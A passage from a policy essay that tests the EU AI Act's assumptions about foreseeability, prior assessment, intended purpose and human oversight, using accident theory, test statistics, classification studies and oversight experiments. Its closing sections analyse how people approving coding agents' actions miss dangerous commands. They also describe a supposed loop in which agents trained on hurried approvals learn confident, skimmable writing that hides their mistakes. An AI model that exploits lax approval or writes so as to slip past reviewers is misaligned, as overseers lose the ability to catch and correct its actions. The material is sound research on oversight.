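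Knight's distinction does not undermine the foreseeability assumption where a record exists or can accumulate without much harm. The assumption can also become more reasonable over time, as uncertainty about a product turns into measurable risk.

### Perrow's accidents and the oversight assumption

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Stuck valves were a familiar hazard, but the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They also cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument suggested that the system held too much water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, and about half the core melted.

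The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, in systems that have both of two properties. Their parts interact in ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand, and they are tightly coupled, so one event follows another with little slack or time to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, since each new device can interact with the other parts.

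Perrow's theory applies most directly to the oversight assumption. Suppose an employer runs several agents. One misreads a date and marks a vacancy as filled. A second then sends rejections to 300 applicants, and a third deletes their files because the company keeps no data on rejected candidates. The last two agents do what the employer set them up to do, and the sequence takes a minute. A recruiter who reads the log after lunch can understand what happened but is too late to stop it.

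Perrow's critics have evidence from aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run complicated, fast operations with very few disasters. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied these organisations and attributed their safety to constant training, overlapping checks and a readiness to let junior staff halt an operation. But these organisations spend heavily on oversight, and a firm that buys an AI agent to save labour has a reason to limit that spending.

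Loosening the coupling is easier. If the employer holds every rejection and deletion for 24 hours, the recruiter can undo a mistake without having foreseen it. The delay matters little for rejection letters but a great deal for an agent that defends a network against attack.

### Collingridge's dilemma and prior assessment

David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that change has become slow and expensive. For example, refiners began to add lead to petrol in the 1920s, car makers designed engines around the fuel, and governments then needed decades to remove it.

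Under the prior-assessment assumption, a system is checked while it is still easy to change but poorly understood. That was acceptable for boilers because a new boiler is much like the old ones, and engineers already know how those fail. But a general-purpose model may have abilities that its developer discovers only after release, when thousands of firms have built products on it.

The dilemma is weaker for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can change it overnight. It still remains, since a change that fixes one customer's problem can break another's product, and the earlier tests no longer describe the model that people are using. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later, which shifts effort from the first assessment to keeping the decision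 reversible.

### How little a clean test proves

Statistics puts a number on the weakness of prior assessment. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, and a provider runs $n$ independent tests. The probability that it passes them all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would still happen one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

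After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A ranking tool that handles 2,000 applications a year could therefore fail up to 0.6 times a year, which is reassuring. For a chatbot with a billion uses a day, the same test results are compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the provider cannot tell from these tests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of customer use.

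Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years, and showing an improvement on human drivers would take much longer.

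| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| A rate 20 percent lower, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The two columns differ because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Testing works for frequent harms but becomes impractical as harms get rarer, so safer products are harder to verify. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. They called for supplementing test driving with other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and for regulation that changes as evidence comes in.

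Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the company analysed 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 and found 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had. The evidence is encouraging, but the cars drove those miles in taxi service, so it came after release, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation implied it would have to.

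### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/n rule, like the ranking tool's margin of error, holds only if the tests are a random sample of later use and the system stays the same. Running more tests does not fix an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 1 percent of requests to a chatbot are of a kind the testers never included, and the chatbot fails on one in a hundred of those. At a billion requests a day, that makes 100,000 failures a day, and the provider could run a trillion of its usual tests without seeing one. Similarly, a provider that runs 100 tasks 100 times each has 10,000 results but has learned about only 100 tasks.

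Driverless cars illustrate how much the setting matters. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, report in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that over about 50 million miles the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. They counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the cars' crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. A regulator who had seen only the Phoenix data would have overestimated the cars' safety advantage in the other two cities.

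Language models can be sensitive to much smaller differences. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Other experiments have directly measured gaps between models' behaviour in tests and in use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

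A provider can find more harmful answers by asking each test question many times. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. With the most likely next word always selected, which gives a single answer per question, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

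These small probabilities make forecasting possible. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. They estimated the probability that the model would show a particular bad behaviour in response to each question in a test set, then extended the trend from only the ten highest probabilities.

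If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest values. For example, suppose the worst question in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million answers, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast for the worst question in 10,000 is then about one answer in 460, and for the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A provider that has never seen the behaviour in its tests would thus know to expect it after release.

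Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the questions, underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

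This is a real improvement on counting failures, and it answers part of the case against prior assessment. Its limits are also clear:

- **Scale.** The researchers checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses takes six. They expect the method to extend further, but nobody can cheaply check it there.
- **Resemblance.** They drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their wording after a refusal.
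- **A known target.** Each forecast concerns one behaviour that someone defined beforehand. In Knight's terms, the method measures a risk already on the list and leaves uncertainty about the rest untouched.

The last limit matters most for agents. A researcher can check whether an answer contains the recipe for chlorine gas, but it is much harder to define in advance every sequence of harmless-looking steps that ends in damage.

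### Licences for drivers and doctors

One reply to all these arguments is that society already accepts agents whose failures nobody can list. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes and covers a few manoeuvres. No examiner lists the ways a new driver might cause a crash, and no medical board lists the ways a new surgeon might fail. Faroldi uses the same observation to support his own case, since the law places obligations directly on people instead of specifying their purpose and foreseeable misuses.

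The comparison shows that a complete list of failures is unnecessary, because testing, supervision and the threat of losing a licence take its place. A driving examiner who watches someone handle a roundabout can infer a good deal about how they will handle a junction, because people's abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. A doctor practises under supervision for years before working alone. Drivers and doctors also know they can lose their licences. Reed and colleagues doubt that employers can simply treat AI agents like staff, because an agent doesn't reach decisions as a person does and is therefore harder to predict.

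Licensing a human driver also differs in scale from approving driving software. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 650,000 miles, and at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, about seven such lifetimes in a thousand would involve a death. A licensing office that is wrong about one driver therefore does limited harm, but if a million cars run the same software, a mistake in approving it affects all of them.

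Faroldi thinks sufficiently general agents could follow norms as people do, provided developers design them to respond to reasons. This is a hope about future systems, and he admits it is technically demanding. Licensing has better prospects when a system performs a single activity. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, provides for what Reed and colleagues call effectively a driving test for vehicles. A comparable test for a general office agent would have to cover accountancy, recruitment and everything else customers ask it to do.

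### Limiting the damage without predicting the cause

Engineers can limit the severity of an accident without knowing what will cause it, which is a good answer to both Knight and Perrow. A fuse protects a house even though nobody knows which appliance will fail. At Three Mile Island, nobody had foreseen the sequence of errors, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

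The same approach works for many agents. If a bank blocks any payment that would take an agent's spending on a task above €200, no sequence of payments can cost the customer more than that. A cap also makes test results more useful. If testing puts an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, the expected loss from overspending is at most six cents per task, as long as the tests resemble real use.

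Caps work better for money, files and machines than for discrimination or the disclosure of a secret, because nobody can limit those harms to €200. They also apply to each agent separately, so a fault shared by a million copies could still cost €200 million in a day. Finally, the cap must be outside the agent's control. If the agent can raise its own limit or open a second account, the provider must again predict what it will do.

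### Bounded deployments

Faroldi accepts that ordinary risk analysis works again, with some reformulation, when an agent operates within narrow limits. His examples include a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol. Such an assistant has a definite purpose, a short list of possible actions and a setting that testers can reproduce. The limits have to be technical, because an agent can still do a task that is excluded only in writing.

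Riccardo Fina, in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, agrees with Faroldi's diagnosis and proposes a way to assess agents that lack such limits. He scores each risk by the agent's autonomy, its effect on the world, the complexity of its goals and the breadth of its tasks. In his worked example, users become emotionally attached to agents that simulate people, and the risk falls from high to medium after measures such as disclosing that the agent is a machine. The example shows that people can analyse at least some hazards of an open-ended agent. But Faroldi's objections still apply, because the scores are ratings rather than measured frequencies and the process begins with a description of the agent's intended use.

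Bounded deployment has a commercial cost, because customers pay for an agent's generality. Waymo has responded by starting small and expanding. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Each expansion brings new conditions, and evidence about the rarest harms under those conditions builds up slowly. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 86 percent fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. It calculates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. A car no safer than that driver would therefore still have no such crashes about 30 percent of the time.

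## Classification exercises and records of use

The duties the AI Act attaches to a system follow from its intended purpose, so providers, customers and authorities need to roughly agree on what that purpose is. This can be harder for ordinary business software than for a Waymo taxi, which is clearly for carrying passengers. Several groups have tested whether people agree by asking them to sort systems into the Act's tiers. Other researchers have studied how people use AI once they have it.

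### The appliedAI study of 106 systems

The best-known exercise dates from March 2023, when lawmakers were still negotiating. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, Liebl and Klein (2023) classified 106 systems from company departments such as marketing, purchasing and personnel. Both worked for appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business and developed the method with partner companies. They based the classification mainly on the Commission's draft of April 2021 and noted where later proposals from Parliament and the Council differed. Lawyers and experts from the EU institutions reviewed the work.

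| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The true high-risk share could therefore lie anywhere between 18 and 58 percent. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent.

Four parts of the draft caused 35 of the 42 unclear cases: law enforcement (13), product safety legislation (12), critical infrastructure (5) and employment (5). Accounting and finance had the most unclear systems, seven out of ten. For example, the law requires banks to look for money laundering, and the draft did not make clear whether software that helps them do this works "on behalf of" law enforcement authorities.

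Some of the doubt came from the draft's wording, even when a system's purpose was clear. A food company's chatbot suggested recipes and explained how to peel a pineapple. The draft's employment category covered systems that "allocate tasks" according to personal traits. The chatbot fitted its instructions to each user's tastes, and those instructions might count as "tasks", so Liebl and Klein could not rule out the high-risk tier.

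A program that finds weak points in computer networks was harder to classify because its tier depended on who bought it. It does the same job for an accounting firm as for a waterworks, but only the waterworks is critical infrastructure. The final Act's recitals settled this case by excluding components used solely for cybersecurity, but the tier of other products can still depend on the customer.

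The 40 percent figure overstates how often the purpose assumption fails. Liebl and Klein note that some of the uncertainty came from descriptions that lacked detail, and that their discussions with the EU institutions suggested most of the unclear cases would probably fall into the lower tier. Their sample also left out medicine, public administration and other specialised sectors. A system can also have an unclear tier without being dangerous, as the pineapple example shows.

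In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, published the same month, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) reported a similar exercise on German AI products and projects, with experts in computer science and law. They estimated that the 2021 draft would regulate about 30 percent of the systems, and they also often found it unclear whether a provision applied.

### Start-ups under the final Act

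appliedAI's collection later grew to 641 systems, according to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), but the classifications still ignored the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. A better test of the final law is appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026, which covers 628 German AI start-ups with 2,451 uses between them, or about four each. Five language models voted on a tier for each use, based on what the companies' websites said about it. Two reviewers then checked the results, and each start-up received the tier of its riskiest use.

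The reviewers could not classify 69 of the 628 start-ups, or 11 percent. Of the other 559, 25 percent were high-risk, 26 percent had only transparency duties and 48 percent were low-risk.

The fall from 40 to 11 percent may overstate how much clearer the law became. A start-up with one plainly high-risk product can count as classified even if its other products remain doubtful. The researchers also set aside the Article 6(3) exemption, one of the hardest parts of the test, because the Commission had not yet issued guidance on it.

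The language models put 197 of the 559 start-ups in the high-risk tier, and the reviewers cut that to 142. The reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, so the study cannot show how often two people working separately would have agreed.

The institute concludes that the Act's assumption of one intended purpose per use "might not always hold". One start-up in its sample sells motion tracking to both sports organisations and medical clinics. Software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics, and a buyer might not be able to tell from the product's description which it uses.

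### How often raters agree

Researchers who want to measure agreement often use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance alone would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

If raters disagree in 30 percent of comparisons and would be expected to disagree in 60 percent by chance, alpha is 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying only on data with an alpha above about 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and that level.

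*Tough Decisions?*, a 2023 experiment by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, found agreement far below those values. Sixteen people, seven of them with legal training, classified eight systems under the 2021 draft from short descriptions. Four were obvious cases mentioned in the draft, such as a spam filter, and four were cases other scholars had called difficult. Working without help, the participants reached an alpha of 0.32 on the obvious cases and 0.23 on the difficult ones. They chose the right tier for an obvious case only 66 percent of the time.

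A decision tree that led participants through the law in 20 questions raised agreement on the obvious cases to 0.44 but lowered it to 0.09 on the difficult ones. With so few participants, these differences may be noise. Participants spent only about a minute and a half on each case, so the experiment measured first impressions more than considered legal judgement.

Legal experts with more to read agree more closely. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged whether excerpts from technical documentation complied with the Act, which is a different task from choosing a tier. Their alpha was 0.651, rising to 0.786 without two people who leaned in opposite directions. Standardised descriptions may also help. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two researchers and a language model agreed on the tier of 85 percent of 138 uses for phones and wearable devices. But a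 language model had generated those uses in a fixed format, using a separate prompt, so their descriptions were tidier than those of most real products.

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five called a CV-ranking tool high-risk. The other system outlines organs in medical scans and can also estimate facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell.

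The researchers chose the medical system because its classification was contestable, so the split is not evidence of how common such cases are. It does show that people can agree on the facts and still disagree on the tier. A majority of the experts accepted every fact that the researchers' software extracted from the two systems' documentation. But the software found values for only five or six of the 44 facts it looks for in each system, so the experts had to fill in a lot themselves.

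Some people struggle to classify even their own company's AI systems, which they know better than outsiders do. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of one large company who used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the final Act. In the 11 sessions the researchers watched, participants answered more confidently when a system had a clear purpose and often struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about other EU product laws, so stated purpose was not the only obstacle.

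Several participants also answered incorrectly when asked whether their system was intended for a prohibited practice, because they considered how someone might misuse it. The Act requires people to consider what a system is for, not everything it could do. Participants turned most often to definitions and worked examples. The Commission's draft guidelines now offer examples from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026).

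### New York City lets employers decide

The raters in all these exercises had no stake in the result, but employers do when they classify their own hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has allowed employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer judges whether its own tool does.

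For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their recruiters still had enough discretion for the law not to apply. An outsider cannot tell which, a condition the researchers called "null compliance".

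The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement by New York City's consumer protection department in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Every hiring tool had an obvious purpose, but employers could dispute how much the tool influenced the decision, a question that also matters under Article 6(3) of the AI Act. The EU rule gives companies less room because a provider must record any exemption it claims, whereas an employer that decided the New York law did not cover it did not have to publish anything.

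### What people do with general assistants

For a chatbot that answers almost anything, records of use are more informative than the provider's description. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, sorted about a million conversations from consumer accounts with automated classifiers. Nearly 80 percent of use was for practical guidance, information or writing, and by mid-2025 more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work.

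These records show only roughly how much use falls in regulated areas. About 10 percent of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and nearly 6 percent concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. Users were then sending 18 billion messages a week, so the second group came to about a billion. The study has no separate category for legal or employment questions. It also leaves out business accounts, which employers would be most likely to use to rank applicants.

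Newer figures have the same limitation. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares several services by occupation and puts educational work at 16 percent of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai in November 2025. Annex III covers only some educational uses, such as admissions and marking. The records count both a pupil asking for help with fractions and a teacher having the assistant grade an exam as education, but only the teacher's use is on the high-risk list.

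It is also hard to judge the stakes of a message from its topic, since questions about sunscreen and chest pain can fall into the same health category. Usage data can show that people use general assistants in regulated areas on a large scale, which is evidence against the purpose assumption for such products. But because the data are sorted by topic, they don't show how many of those uses are high-risk or how many cause harm.

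### The tools that agents use

What an agent can do depends on the software connected to it. Many developers connect agents to software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard released in November 2024. A developer publishes a small program called a server, which offers an agent one or more tools, such as searching a database or sending an email.

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created up to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, reason about it or change something outside the agent. Fourteen people then checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

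| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Developers publish more tools for reading than for acting, but action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

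Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match them to only a fifth of the servers, and someone can install a tool without an agent ever calling it. The data are also skewed towards programmers, since software tools account for 90 percent of downloads. The rise in action tools may therefore reflect coding agents more than agents in hospitals or personnel departments.

Stein also estimates the stakes of each tool's use, based on a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputations. He matches each tool to an occupation and gives it that occupation's score. Most action tools score near the middle of the scale, while tools for financial transactions score near the top and are growing fast in number. Because the score is set by occupation, a payment tool gets the same score whether an agent uses it to make a small purchase or to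 empty a savings account.

### Evidence for narrow purposes

Much of the same evidence supports the purpose assumption for ordinary software. Liebl and Klein could classify 60 percent of their systems, even though they worked from an early draft and short descriptions. They put nine of ten personnel systems in the high-risk tier and 13 of 14 marketing systems in the low-risk tier. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) accept that the premises they criticise may be "workable in the case of many conventional AI systems".

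Even among tools for agents, Stein classes 86 percent as narrow, meaning they give access to one constrained setting, such as a single company's booking service. Stein also cites a survey of practitioners in which 68 percent typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

The narrow tools account for only 55 percent of downloads, because the few general ones are so popular. Human raters agreed with the language model on which tools were narrow only 72 percent of the time, which Stein calls fair agreement after correcting for chance.

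An agent can also be broad even when each of its tools is narrow. Tools that read a calendar, search personnel files and send email each have a clear purpose. An agent with all three can arrange a meeting, shortlist staff for dismissal or send someone's medical history to the whole office.

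## Experiments on people who oversee AI systems

An employer could try to prevent the worst of these outcomes by having someone watch the agent. The AI Act relies on human oversight for every high-risk system, and more than a hundred experiments bear on its oversight assumption. In most of them, people receive a program's advice and then make the final decision, while in some of the newest, they approve an agent's actions.

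### What the law asks of the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer's own duties under Article 26 are limited. It must follow the instructions, choose suitable overseers and support them, but it remains free to organise its own resources. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or expressly requires anyone to count the errors that overseers catch. An employer could give a trained recruiter 400 ranked applications in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds each, and argue that it had complied.

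Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Those causes include tiredness, workload and a lack of accountability for results, all of which arise in the deployer's workplace. Yet Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the provider controls only the design and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as extending this duty to deployers, but they also see a considerable risk that providers will simply add a warning notice.

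Enforcement would also be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that an overseer was not paying attention.

### Forty-one policies and the studies beneath them

Many governments made human oversight a condition for using algorithms before anyone had shown that it worked. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the policies require.

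In some of these studies, people trust the system too much. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In others, people make decisions worse by overriding the system. American judges often detain defendants whom a risk assessment tool recommends for release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The police evidence is easier to interpret because a face match is either right or wrong, while a judge who departs from a risk score may be considering something the score leaves out. That could explain some of the detentions, but it does not justify the racial difference.

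Common remedies did little in the studies Green reviewed. Explanations of a system's output did not help people use it better and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green attributes much of this to agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to check its predictions.

He adds that oversight rules can do harm by shifting blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

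### When people and AI do better together

Green selected studies that bore on his argument, so a systematic count is a useful check. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

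$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g = -0.23$, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$).

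One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same kind of participants and the same interface:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

On 10,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 2,700 mistakes, and human involvement would add 400 more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If so, this kind of oversight will become less useful as AI systems improve, unless the overseers have information the systems lack.

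Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. This matters for Article 14 because providers are likely to offer both as aids to interpretation.

The meta-analysis measures average performance, but lawmakers want overseers mainly to prevent serious mistakes, so it does not settle whether oversight protects people. A recruiter who slightly lowers a ranking tool's overall accuracy may still correct the ranking of an applicant whose two-column CV the tool misread. The results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation.

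### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, directly tested whether human oversight protects against discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

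The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict the results of both tasks from personal details. Each professional made twelve choices between two of these people as an employee or borrower, and earned money according to how well one of the chosen people had done.

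A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told participants who had an AI which kind it was, showed them its preferences and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

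The warning did not measurably change how far they followed the advice. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, however, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The researchers therefore concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14 names only automation bias, so a provider could follow it closely and still not address algorithm aversion. Frequent overrides are poor evidence of good oversight if people override recommendations they should have followed.

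The payment scheme may explain some of the result. In the hiring task, the generic model was right 91 percent of the time and the fair one 85 percent. Most participants would have earned more by following either model than by using their own judgement. Real employers can create similar pressure. In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their company's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the models.

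### How people approve an agent's actions

A hiring tool gives a recruiter one score per applicant, but an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. The best data on such frequent requests come from coding agents, which often stop for approval before they change a file or run a command. Most of these agents are probably outside Article 14, because an agent can be an AI system under the Act without being high-risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. But the people approving their actions have the same task that Article 14 would give the overseer of a hiring agent.

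Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). This rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced a single request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

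Anthropic published these results to support replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Adding the testers' judgement to that check would have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053. The testers worked in a test environment, where their mistakes could not harm anything of their own. Engineers working on their company's live database might be more careful, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

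Human oversight can fail partly because approval requests don't always show people what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a request that did not reveal its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because the paper covers only reported problems, its counts don't measure how often approval fails.

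More detail about a single command may not be enough either, because an agent can do harm by combining actions that are each permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens for such cases. The conventional screen omits the action's details, the relevant policy, the earlier steps and their combined consequence.

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced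 in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval is the default setting, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. The pattern is consistent with users moving from approving every step to watching and intervening, but it does not show whether they intervene at the right moments.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

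Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue a goal while checking the agent's work, and plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can read them. People start to approve by habit. Because the agent does the work, they also lose practice at the task and know less about its current state, which leaves them least prepared for the rare failures that require them to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

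Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way, and the agents' mistakes will become harder to spot.

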